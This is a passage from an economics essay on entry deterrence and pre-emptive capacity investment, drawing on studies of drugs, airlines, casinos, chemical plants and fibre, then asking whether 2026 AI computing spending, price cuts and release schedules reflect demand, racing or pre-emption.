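If firm 1 did not try to keep the newcomer out, it would build in proportion to the number of customers, and the last column would be 30 in every row. The higher values for medium-sized markets are the sign of deterrence.

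Ellison and Ellison applied the test to 63 drugs that lost patent protection in the United States between 1986 and 1992, allowing makers of cheap generic copies to enter the market. They measured each drug's market size by its revenue in the three years before expiry. The investments they examined included sales visits to doctors, which they costed at $10 a minute.

| Drugs, grouped by revenue | Average annual revenue ($ million) | Share with a generic competitor within three years | Sales visits as a share of revenue |
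|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.9 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Second | 7.6 | 43% | 1.3% |
| Third | 22.2 | 86% | 5.5% |
| Fourth | 52.3 | 80% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 127.4 | 92% | 4.2% |

Sales visits also help the makers of generics, because pharmacists often dispense a copy when a doctor prescribes the brand. The visits are therefore a soft investment, and a company that wants to deter generics should make fewer of them. Companies did spend least on the drugs whose future was most uncertain. But a few heavily advertised drugs strongly influenced the averages, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of two tests. Ellison and Ellison concluded that the evidence was "not very strong".

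The test works only for investments that would otherwise rise or fall steadily with market size. For example, if visiting family doctors were profitable only for very popular drugs, spending could fall and then rise with market size even if companies weren't trying to deter entry.

### Airlines and casinos

An airline that already flies from both Cleveland and Washington Dulles can easily start flying between them. When Southwest Airlines served both ends of a route, its chance of entering that route in any quarter was 18.5%, about 70 times higher than when it served only one. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) follows seven major carriers from 1993 to 2004 on 704 routes that Southwest threatened in this way.

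Incumbent carriers cut fares before Southwest began flying their routes. By the time Southwest had opened at the second of a route's two airports, fares on that route were 17% below their level two to three years earlier. They eventually fell by 29% once Southwest was flying the route, so more than half of the drop came before it started service there. Falling costs at the airports explained little of this, because the incumbents' fares on other routes from the same airports fell much less.

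The airlines showed little sign of adding the extra capacity that Dixit's factory model would predict. The numbers of seats and flights did not rise significantly, while the share of seats filled rose by about 12%. One possible reason is that an airline can move its planes to another route within months, so adding flights would not have committed it to staying on the route.

A low fare doesn't commit a carrier to keeping fares low. Glenn Ellison explains in his MIT lecture that a low price can still deter a newcomer that doesn't know its rival's costs, since the newcomer may take it as a sign that those costs are low. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that the carriers may have been building loyalty among their best customers. Loyalty would help a carrier even if Southwest came anyway, so the fare cuts alone don't show that the carriers were trying to keep it out.

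Goolsbee and Syverson therefore looked at 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it opened at the second airport. Its entry on these routes was almost certain in advance. In the quarter before Southwest opened, fares were about 6% below their earlier level on these routes and about 13% below it on the threatened routes. The difference is consistent with deterrence, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal cuts on both groups.

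A casino that expands its gaming floor can't move the added space to another town. Cookson's *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (2017) used data on plans to open new American casinos and found that nearby casinos expanded when it was uncertain whether the new casino would open, but not when its entry was assured. The average expansion of 2,300 square feet was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail. Cookson concluded that expanding can deter entry, especially where newcomers face other large barriers. Some of those plans may have failed anyway, since a casino has more reason to expand when a rival's plan already looks weak.

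The casinos are the best evidence here that firms use physical capacity to keep rivals out, and that this sometimes works. But an effect of that size would stop only about seven of 100 planned casinos.

### Getting in early

Firms can also try to discourage rivals by entering a market before it is profitable. Drive-in cinemas spread across the United States after the Second World War while the equipment was getting cheaper and better, so an owner who opened early paid more. Gil and colleagues studied 2,713 counties between 1945 and 1957, using the share of warm days in each county to measure market size because drive-ins closed in cold weather. The chance that someone opened a drive-in before 1950 did not rise steadily with the share of warm days, whereas without pre-emption it would have.

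They then used a model to estimate what would have happened if owners could have committed to their opening plans in advance. Compared with that case, pre-emption increased the number of early entrants by as much as 50% in mid-size markets, but it did not change the number of cinemas in the long run. Entry costs rose by about 5% and the expected value of the firms fell by about 1%. The owners rushed one another, like the two builders in the earlier timing example, but none stayed out of the market as a result.

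Competitors also affected when hospitals bought MRI scanners. Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, separated two reasons for this. A hospital can lose patients to a neighbour that has a scanner (business stealing), or it can change its own adoption date to pre-empt the neighbour. Competition changed adoption dates substantially, mostly through business stealing. Pre-emption accounted for a small but statistically significant share of the change, so counting every response to a competitor as pre-emption would greatly exaggerate its role.

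Dafny's *Entry Deterrence in Hospital Procedure Markets* found stronger signs of deterrence in heart procedures, which hospitals perform better with practice. Hospitals facing a possible new competitor appeared to do more of these procedures, which would make those hospitals harder to compete with later.

### Chemical plants

Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, examined 38 chemical products and found that established firms rarely built excess capacity to deter entry and generally invested in similar ways to newcomers. Lieberman's companion study of 39 products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found a different pattern after entry. In industries with few producers, established firms resisted newcomers by investing faster, but cut back to make room when another established firm expanded.

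DuPont is the best-known exception. It was the largest American producer of titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint, paper and plastics. In the 1970s it began building a plant about twice the usual size. Lieberman (2000), in *The Magnesium Industry in Transition*, cites Pankaj Ghemawat's 1984 study of the titanium dioxide industry for its example of a dominant firm expanding pre-emptively.

DuPont had two advantages when it expanded its titanium dioxide capacity to pre-empt rivals. Teaching slides titled *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* list it as the only company with a chloride process that could use cheap, low-grade ore. They also put the price elasticity of demand at about −0.3, so customers buy only about 3% more when the price falls by 10%. A plant that raised the industry's output by 10% would therefore push the price down by about 27%, and a competitor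 with higher costs would have little reason to build another. Rosenbaum's *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing* uses market and cost data to show how DuPont could have held the price low enough to stop its rivals from expanding.

That is evidence that the strategy was possible, but DuPont also had ordinary reasons to grow. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case over the expansion in 1978 and dismissed it in 1980 because it found that DuPont's lower costs, demand forecasts and economies of scale justified its plans. Even with access to company documents, the commission could not identify spending that made sense only as a way to stop rivals.

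Dow Chemical's motive in magnesium was clearer. In the 1960s, when several companies planned to enter, it announced spare capacity, promised aluminium makers six years of price cuts, and started building a new plant, which it then put on hold. No company entered on a large scale, and by the early 1970s Dow was again the only American producer. But its spare capacity came from plants the government had built during the Second World War. Lieberman points out that Dow never built excess capacity when it had to pay the full cost.

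Once growing demand had used up the spare capacity, Dow stopped investing and doubled its price in 1974. Alcoa entered two years later. Dow still had more than 60% of US capacity for many years, but imports and newer plants abroad wore down its lead, and it left the industry in 1998 after storms damaged its last plant.

### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s, companies such as Level 3, Qwest, Williams Communications and Global Crossing raced to lay fibre-optic cable between cities and under the oceans. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year, a claim that came from the carrier WorldCom and reappeared in a 1998 US Commerce Department report. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold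 at Odlyzko's.

Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre laid in it, so each company buried many more strands than it needed. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send much more data through each strand. By 2002, most long-distance fibre in the United States was unused, and the price of capacity had collapsed.

Unused fibre did not keep anyone out, although it resembles the idle factory capacity in Spence's model. The companies built at about the same time, and anyone who believed the demand forecast could see room for several networks. In Ellison and Ellison's terms, the companies thought the market was too large for deterrence.

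The carrier 360networks went bankrupt in 2001. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and WorldCom followed in 2002, and WorldCom's bankruptcy was then the largest in US history. Global Crossing had listed assets of $22.4 billion, but Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. India's VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea network that the conglomerate Tyco had spent billions of dollars building.

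Level 3 was an early builder that survived. It raised $500 million in 2002 from investors including Berkshire Hathaway, then bought Williams's network in 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011. Other companies had laid cable just as early and lost everything, so Level 3's access to cash in the bust probably mattered more than its head start.

### What carries over to AI

As Kshirsagar and Chen point out, AI chips lose their usefulness much sooner than the assets left over from the telecoms bust, such as fibre. Owners of fibre can even increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Suppose a developer owns twice the computing that its customers need, its chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread. If it stops buying chips, the surplus disappears in two and a half years even if demand never grows, and in just over one year if demand grows by 50% a year.

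Chips have a shorter useful life than DuPont's plant, so a competitor can more easily wait out a glut of them, and a developer that wants its spare capacity to keep deterring rivals has to keep buying new ones. Buildings and grid connections last much longer, and a company that buys them cheaply after a bust could gain as the buyers of fibre did.

Demand for AI has also grown much faster than internet traffic did. The 12-fold annual growth in Anthropic's revenue is close to the rate that WorldCom wrongly claimed for the internet. Fast growth makes deterrence a less likely motive, because there is room for more competitors. It also makes forecasting errors larger. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the 47% quarterly rate of its latest quarter, it would rise 4.7-fold in a year. A developer that had ordered enough capacity for another 12-fold year would have more than two and a half times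 what it needed.

Google and SpaceX rent computing to Anthropic, so they have less to gain from its failure than Dow had from a competitor's. The telecoms companies had similar ties, but for much smaller sums. Carriers swapped capacity with each other, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, then took losses when those customers failed.

There are also several large AI developers, whereas Dow acted alone. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022), in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy*, explain that all the established firms benefit when one of them keeps a newcomer out, so each may spend too little on it. If stopping a start-up costs $60 million and is worth $40 million to each of three developers, none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $60 million. But AI start-ups already face high costs for chips and researchers,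 and in the casino study, deterrence was most viable under those conditions. The large orders that developers place to serve their own customers may be enough to discourage a start-up without anyone paying extra.

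## Is AI spending driven by demand or by rivals?

The studies of casinos and drive-in cinemas could compare places where a newcomer was a threat with places where none was. AI offers no such comparison, because all the large companies face the same rivals in the same fast-growing market. But each possible motive should still lead a company to behave differently.

Rivals can lead a company to spend more in two ways. In a race, the company spends more because its rivals do, for fear of losing customers or falling behind. In pre-emption, it spends more so that its rivals will spend less.

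| | Spending follows demand | Race | Pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of capacity | High, apart from forecasting errors | High at first, but low if everyone's orders arrive together | Some idle, or busy only because prices are low |
| A rival announces a bigger order | Order the same or slightly less, since the rival will serve some of the customers | Order more | Order less, since that rival has already committed itself |
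| Spare capacity | Rent it to anyone | Rent it out or train the next model on it | Keep control of it, so that the threat to undercut rivals stays credible |
| Returns look poor | Cut new orders | Keep ordering while rivals do | Keep ordering only if a rival might still withdraw |

A company that sees Google order more chips may conclude that Google expects more customers, raise its own forecast, and order more chips too, even if it does not care about competing with Google. Companies' responses to rivals' announcements would be the most revealing evidence if those announcements contained no news about demand.

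### The case for demand

Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan to $220 billion in July. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even this would not meet the year's demand and that he expected the same in 2027 (Hindustan Times, 2026). On October 23 he said that capacity at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was largely sold out through 2027 and that a good part of 2028 was sold too, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). A week later he told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). 华尔街见闻 reported that AWS had $578 billion of unfilled orders, which is more than two and a half times Amazon's capital spending for the year.

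Growth also sped up at Amazon's large cloud competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026).

| Cloud business | Annual growth, previous quarter | Annual growth, latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 37% | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 43% | 48% |
| Oracle | 47% | 62% |
| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% |

If these companies were only taking customers from one another, they could not all speed up at once.

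Amazon also sells computing to companies that compete with it. Its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026) list new AWS agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Oracle, and Jassy plans to sell Amazon's Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027. He expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them. None of this fits a strategy of keeping computing away from competitors.

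However, "sold out" means that customers have reserved the capacity, not that they are using it. A customer that fears a shortage may reserve more than it expects to need. Some of the largest reservations also come from AI developers. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about a fifth of the AWS backlog, and its minimum commitment to Google equals about a fifth of the $561 billion Google Cloud backlog that Heffernan (2026) reports in *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*. If Anthropic orders more because OpenAI does, Amazon and Google see only a larger order, so a race among developers looks to them like demand.

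Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks worries about the spending are overblown because the growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue shows that people will pay for AI, according to Mint (2026). Anthropic's accounts support this. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic had ordered that compute long before, so its supply "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". When demand rose, Anthropic had to buy more at short notice, whereas a company that had overbuilt to frighten rivals would have had chips to spare.

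According to Tom's Hardware, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Better efficiency and a change in the mix of products may explain part of this increase. Yet serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44%. About two-thirds went to training, research and the company's own use, while customers were hitting usage limits.

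That division was partly a choice. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its compute, about $0.9 billion worth, from research to customers, and each extra dollar had earned only half the average, its revenue would have been about $3 billion higher in those six months. Anthropic apparently expected the research to be worth more than that. A developer without rivals would also train new models, because better ones attract more customers, but it would lose less by training them slowly. The shortage therefore reflects both customer demand and how much computing Anthropic thought it needed to keep up with other developers.

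### The case for rivalry

Executives have said repeatedly that building too little is the greater risk. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects several of their statements. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on July 23, 2024, that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Alphabet could use any surplus itself and that the infrastructure would last a long time. This is the newsvendor rule for a company whose spare capacity has other uses, and it would apply even if Alphabet had no rivals.

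Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came closer to describing a race on September 18, 2025. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was higher if Meta built for superintelligence in five years and it was possible in three. Meta would then be "out of position" on what he considered the most important technology in history. If he thought the two mistakes equally likely, he must have expected being late to cost Meta more than $200 billion.

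Dario Amodei said on December 3, 2025 that if Anthropic bought too little compute, it would have to turn customers away and "send them to my competitors". He also said that competition between companies created "a lot of pressure to push things". Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, according to 华尔街见闻.

These are all reasons to race, and none of the four executives spoke of making a rival spend less. They would have good reason to avoid saying so, because the statement could become evidence in an antitrust case. Executives also tend to see the excess in other companies' plans. Amodei worried about unnamed players who "pull the risk dial too far". Sam Altman said on September 1, 2026, that he was worried about the world's plans but not OpenAI's. If every company thinks its own orders are prudent and everyone else's are reckless, we can't tell from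 interviews how much of the total is excessive.

In the autumn of 2025, AWS was growing by 20% a year, while Google Cloud grew by 33.5% and Azure almost twice as fast as AWS. Jassy had raised capital spending to a record to keep up in an "arms race", according to Business Standard's *Amazon cloud growth boosts investor confidence amid AI spending boom*. Before the increase in July, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. It looks to have been chasing faster-growing rivals, but it had also said that it was struggling to get new data centres online, so it may have been spending to serve existing demand that it could not yet meet.

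Analysts have raised their estimates of the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure for the 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183% since first making them, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint. The usual revision over the past decade was 33%. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, while the estimate for Microsoft rose the least, by 78%.

Companies racing one another would make such revisions, but so would companies that had all underestimated the same demand. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Amazon's July increase of $20 billion came mainly from the higher cost of memory chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. But rivals may be partly responsible for that cost, since they are competing for the same chips. Alphabet gave a different reason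 when it raised its 2026 plan by $15 billion, saying that capacity to meet growing demand was arriving faster.

Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, can fall even when each project is as profitable as before, so a fall is weaker evidence that rivalry is driving spending than it may seem. Amazon's went from an inflow of $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 to an outflow of $42.4 billion a year later. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's was negative too. Suppose every $100 spent on data centres brings in $40 a year for the next four years. A company that spends $100 every year takes in $160 a year from its earlier projects and has $60 left over. If it instead doubles its spending every year, then in the year it spends $100 its earlier projects bring in only $37.50, leaving it $62.50 short, even though each project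 is just as profitable.

The return on existing capacity is more informative. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or from about 35% of sales to 39%. By these figures, Amazon's returns do not yet look poor, so nobody has seen whether it would keep spending if they did.

Meta's spending is more plausibly driven by rivals. It has no major cloud business, so it cannot justify its spending with outside customers' orders, as Amazon can. Investors reacted badly in October 2025 when it planned to spend more, and a year later it raised the lower end of its 2026 plan again, to $135 billion, despite negative free cash flow. Yet Meta has also signed up for computing from AWS, which suggests that it is using the capacity it owns. It may be racing to build better models, but it doesn't seem to be holding idle capacity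 to deter rivals.

### What the spending implies about productivity

If spending reflects expected demand, it should show how productive companies expect AI to be. Wachter and Wachter infer this by assuming that companies keep investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself. In their model, the amount of capital worth having rises in proportion to productivity, so companies that expect AI to become twice as productive will want twice as much computing capacity.

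The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the cost of replacing the quarter of their capital that wears out each year, which puts the whole stock at $620 billion. They put the five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, using forecasts for the last two years. If productivity rises by a factor m, the model requires

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

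The first term in the brackets covers replacing what wears out in the first year, the second covers enlarging the stock to its new size, and the third covers maintaining the larger stock for three more years. Solving for m gives about 2.7, a productivity gain of roughly 170%.

That gain alone adds about 5 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030. The larger figures depend on further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, and Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of each. With both jumps, the paper's abstract gives 58 points of extra growth, though its introduction gives about 40. The investment data therefore support only the low end of the range.

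The calculation also treats every dollar as a bet on productivity. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, and its owner expects $85 million from customers and another $15 million because a rival will scale back. The owner builds it, and Wachter and Wachter's method infers that customers must be worth $100 million. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) makes the same objection, noting that overbuilding or strategic pre-emption would make the 170% an overestimate. Removing part of the spending from the equation shows how much difference this could make:

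| Share of 2024–27 spending aimed at rivals | Implied productivity factor | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 169% |
| A fifth | 2.2 | 124% |
| A third | 1.9 | 94% |
| Half | 1.6 | 56% |

The BIS's baseline estimate is that spending is 1.5 times the efficient amount, which would make a third of it excess. Removing that third would reduce the implied gain by more than a third, because the five companies would have spent $620 billion over four years just to maintain what they had in 2022.

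Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the problem, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 work on over-investment in winner-take-all research races. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the productivity jump still looks large. But this check does not remove the bias, because a company that expects to be the sole survivor also expects to take over its rivals' customers, and the formula counts the revenue from those customers as higher productivity.

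Other errors could work in the opposite direction, making spending understate what companies expect from AI. A company with market power may build less than its customers would pay for, to keep prices high. Companies that cannot get enough chips or power also spend less than they would like. The paper does not estimate how much one company's spending responds to another's, the figure needed to work out how large the correction for rivalry should be.

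Such an estimate would need an event that changed one company's spending for reasons unrelated to AI demand, such as a court ruling that blocked a data-centre site. Researchers could then see whether its rivals raised or cut their own spending. The study of MRI scanners could compare many local hospital markets, but the largest AI companies compete in roughly one market, and half a dozen of them do most of the spending.

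### Booms that depend on confidence

Companies can also spend heavily at the same time without responding to one another. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. AI does work that people used to do, so income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. The extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, which justifies the high share prices that encouraged companies to build.

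A simplified example shows why both outcomes are possible. A data centre that costs $120 million and earns $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $100 million at an interest rate of 10% and $200 million at 5%. If investors expect enough building to bring the rate down to 5%, building is profitable, so they build and the rate falls as they expected. If they expect little building, the rate stays at 10% and nobody builds.

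High valuations are therefore rational in Caballero's model, but they last only while investors stay confident. If investors lose confidence, valuations fall, companies stop building, and the economy can return to the low-investment outcome. Higher AI productivity can rule out that outcome, in which case a loss of confidence could not end the boom. Faster obsolescence of equipment can rule out the high-investment outcome instead.

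Kshirsagar and Chen argue that AI chips become obsolete very fast, with a useful life of one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. Chips costing $60 billion appear as an expense of $10 billion a year over six years, but $30 billion a year over two. The consultancy Bain estimates that AI companies will be $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need by 2030. Kshirsagar and Chen calculate that using the shorter lives raises this shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion a year.

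If they are right, AWS's 39% margin is overstated, and Pichai's reassurance that surplus infrastructure will have a long useful life does not apply to the chips. They think understating costs lets companies charge low prices while still reporting profits, and lock in business customers before the real costs appear. Companies would then be using their spending against rivals, even though customers were using all the capacity.

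In October 2025, Kshirsagar and Chen expected models' abilities to level off, but that has not happened. How long chips last is still disputed. In a shortage, customers rent old chips because they cannot get enough new ones, so the best evidence will come when supply catches up.

The economist Servaas Storm goes further in *Russell's Teapot* (2026), arguing that banks and technology companies invested mostly out of fear of missing out and that AI's productivity gains will be too small to justify the cost. Storm cites a survey of 6,000 companies in four countries, in which around 80% of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on jobs or productivity over three years. Storm also claims that language models cannot reason and that their developers are nowhere near making a profit. The first claim is out of date for the models of 2026, and Anthropic reported its first operating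 profit for the quarter in which the paper appeared, although it made a loss in the next. The survey is harder to dismiss, because businesses that see no gain may eventually stop paying for AI.

### Telling the motives apart

The evidence against pre-emption is clearest for the largest companies. They report full order books, rent computing to competitors and raise their spending plans together. If any of them hoped to make another hyperscaler retreat by spending more, it has failed so far, since analysts' spending estimates rose for all five. Smaller cloud companies are easier to discourage, and the investment bank UBS expects some of them to delay projects or merge. But UBS blames their debts and uncertain future income, which would be a problem even if no rival were trying to push them out.

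Demand and racing are much harder to separate, partly because they reinforce each other. In the earlier newsvendor example, a developer ordered 120 megawatts to serve uncertain demand, and 130 if a shortage would also mean losing future business. Suppose that business would go to a rival. If demand halved, the two orders would be 60 and 65 megawatts, so the extra capacity ordered because of the rival would fall from 10 megawatts to 5, even though the developer was just as worried about losing customers. If spending fell after demand fell, that would therefore not prove that rivals had never mattered.

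A race would be easier to recognise if companies kept ordering more capacity after they could no longer fill what they had. UBS lists weaker use of cloud capacity and a marked slowdown in AI developers' revenue among the signs that would make it reconsider its forecasts. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, while Amazon and Alphabet still expect to spend significantly more in 2027, but this isn't yet a sign of a race because Amazon's and Alphabet's capacity is still selling. Capital expenditure will also be a slow indicator, since companies will be paying for data centres they ordered in 2025 and 2026 whatever happens to demand, so new orders would show a change in their plans sooner.

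## Effects on prices, release schedules and borrowing

Prices should reveal idle capacity even sooner than new orders do, because a developer with spare chips can cut its prices the same day.

Suppose a developer charges $3 for a service and has 60 customers, each of whom uses one unit of compute. Each 25-cent price cut would bring in ten more customers. A unit costs $1.50 to book and nothing more to use. If the developer has not yet booked any compute, its best price is $3, which earns a profit of $90. If it has already paid for 90 units under a take-or-pay contract, its bill no longer depends on how much it sells, so its best price is the one that brings in the most revenue. That is $2.25, at which 90 customers pay a total of $202.50, compared with $180 at $3. Serving free users on idle chips also adds nothing to the bill, and those users may start paying later.

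A developer with only 60 units would lose $45 on its existing customers if it made the same price cut, and it would have no capacity for new ones. It could move 30 units from research to customers, but this would raise its revenue by only $22.50, or 75 cents per unit. The cut would be worthwhile only if each of those units was worth less than 75 cents to research, which is half of what it costs.

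Anthropic was short of compute, so on this reasoning it should not have been cutting prices in 2026, but it did.

### The price cuts of 2026

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) lists the summer's price changes by date. The later ones are reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026), Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

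| Date in 2026 | Change | Dollars per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and the small model Luna | Sol 5 / 30, Luna 1 / 6 |
| June 30 | Anthropic launches Sonnet 5 at a temporary price | 2 / 10 |
| July 24 | Anthropic launches Opus 5 | 5 / 25 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% and its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% | Luna 0.20 / 1.20, Terra 2 / 12 |
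| August | OpenAI cuts Sol by more than 20% | Below 4 / 24 if the cut applied equally to both |
| September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 |
| December 1 | Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon due to end | 4 / 20 |

Anthropic dropped its plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5, according to Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*. The Swedish outlet cited an index by the data firm Silicon Data, which found that customers' costs for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July.

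OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the July price cuts as passing on savings that GPT‑5.6 had made in its own running costs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, the model's changes to OpenAI's chip software lowered serving costs by 20%, and another improvement sped up token generation by more than 15%. If both applied in full, the cost per token would fall by about 30%, which could account for Terra's price cut but not Luna's.

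Competition from China probably explains much of the rest. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart on which Luna, at its old price, would have offered worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's models are open, so it can put pressure on OpenAI's prices without owning many chips. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reported that Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some customers now used expensive models only for complex work. Yeni Şafak reported that open models' share of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, though Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending.

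A developer without spare chips might also cut its prices because it has become more efficient. If the developer with 60 units learns to use 20% less compute per customer, it can serve 75 customers. Its best price drops from $3 to about $2.63, and its revenue rises from $180 to $197.

Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, but Anthropic said a typical workload would cost about 40% less. Customers must therefore be using fewer tokens, or more of the cheap kind, since the price of rereading text that the model has already processed fell by 60%. Anthropic stated that its September reductions combined lower prices with better efficiency "while preserving our margins", as Tom's Hardware reported. Its overall margins did shrink in the third quarter as spending on computing rose, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. But Anthropic had to buy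 $5.0 billion of compute at short notice that quarter, so a shortage is a likelier cause than idle chips.

Chip rents are a separate check on demand for computing. Token prices had tumbled by October, which raised doubts about the strength of that demand (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). A month later, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices had fallen during the year while chip rents had risen. A glut would have pushed both down. Rents can rise while token prices fall if each token needs less chip time. If a token needs half as much and rents rise by 20%, it costs 40% less to produce. Higher rents also make it more expensive to undercut a rival, as in the earlier example of resale.

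Price per token can be a misleading measure of cost when models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. OpenAI estimated that a task costing $1 on the leading models of a year earlier cost about 6 cents on Luna. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, cited by Realtid, Opus 5 at a medium setting matched the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its highest setting on results and cost per task. Luna at its highest setting performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash but cost almost twice as much. Chinese models' price advantage is therefore much smaller than token prices suggest, at least for difficult work.

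Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace, according to Yeni Şafak. Usage would have to rise tenfold to offset that cut. A developer short of chips could handle that increase only by using about a tenth as much compute per task, so how far it can cut prices depends on efficiency as much as on demand.

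Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released low-priced models within eight days in July 2026, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 competed with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8. Meta's pricing is more likely than SpaceX's to be driven by capacity already paid for, because Meta has no large cloud business through which to rent out spare chips, while SpaceX gives up rent on any chip it uses for Grok. But newcomers often charge low prices to win their first customers, so Meta's price is at best weak evidence that spare capacity drove it.

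### Free access and usage limits

Anthropic gives away some use of Claude even though it is short of compute. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access cost the company at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 and $640 million a year later, about 7% of its compute bill. The real cost was higher because that compute could have served paying customers. If it had, and each dollar of compute had earned half the average revenue, Anthropic would have taken in another $2.2 billion.

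Even without idle chips, Anthropic had a reason to offer free access as an investment in later business sales. It told investors that individual users were a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude press their employers to buy it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Usage limits follow capacity more closely than subscription prices do. A subscriber pays a flat fee, and the limit sets how much computing that fee buys. When Anthropic ran short of capacity in the spring of 2026, it tightened its limits at peak hours, and OpenAI offered to double its own. Anthropic raised its limits again when it launched Opus 5.5. By then it was receiving more capacity from SpaceX, but the new model also used less compute per task, so the two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI made a similar change in July, leaving subscription prices unchanged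 but letting work on Luna and Terra use fewer credits (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*).

### Release schedules

A developer can also use spare chips to train its next model sooner. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive, because new models drive usage and revenue. If a model takes nine months to develop and a developer has chips for only one project at a time, it can release a model every nine months. With three times as much research computing, it could overlap three projects and release a model every three months.

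Anthropic had no idle chips on which to run the extra projects almost for free, so its research displaced sales. It chose research anyway because its models quickly lose their appeal, and most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out within about three months.

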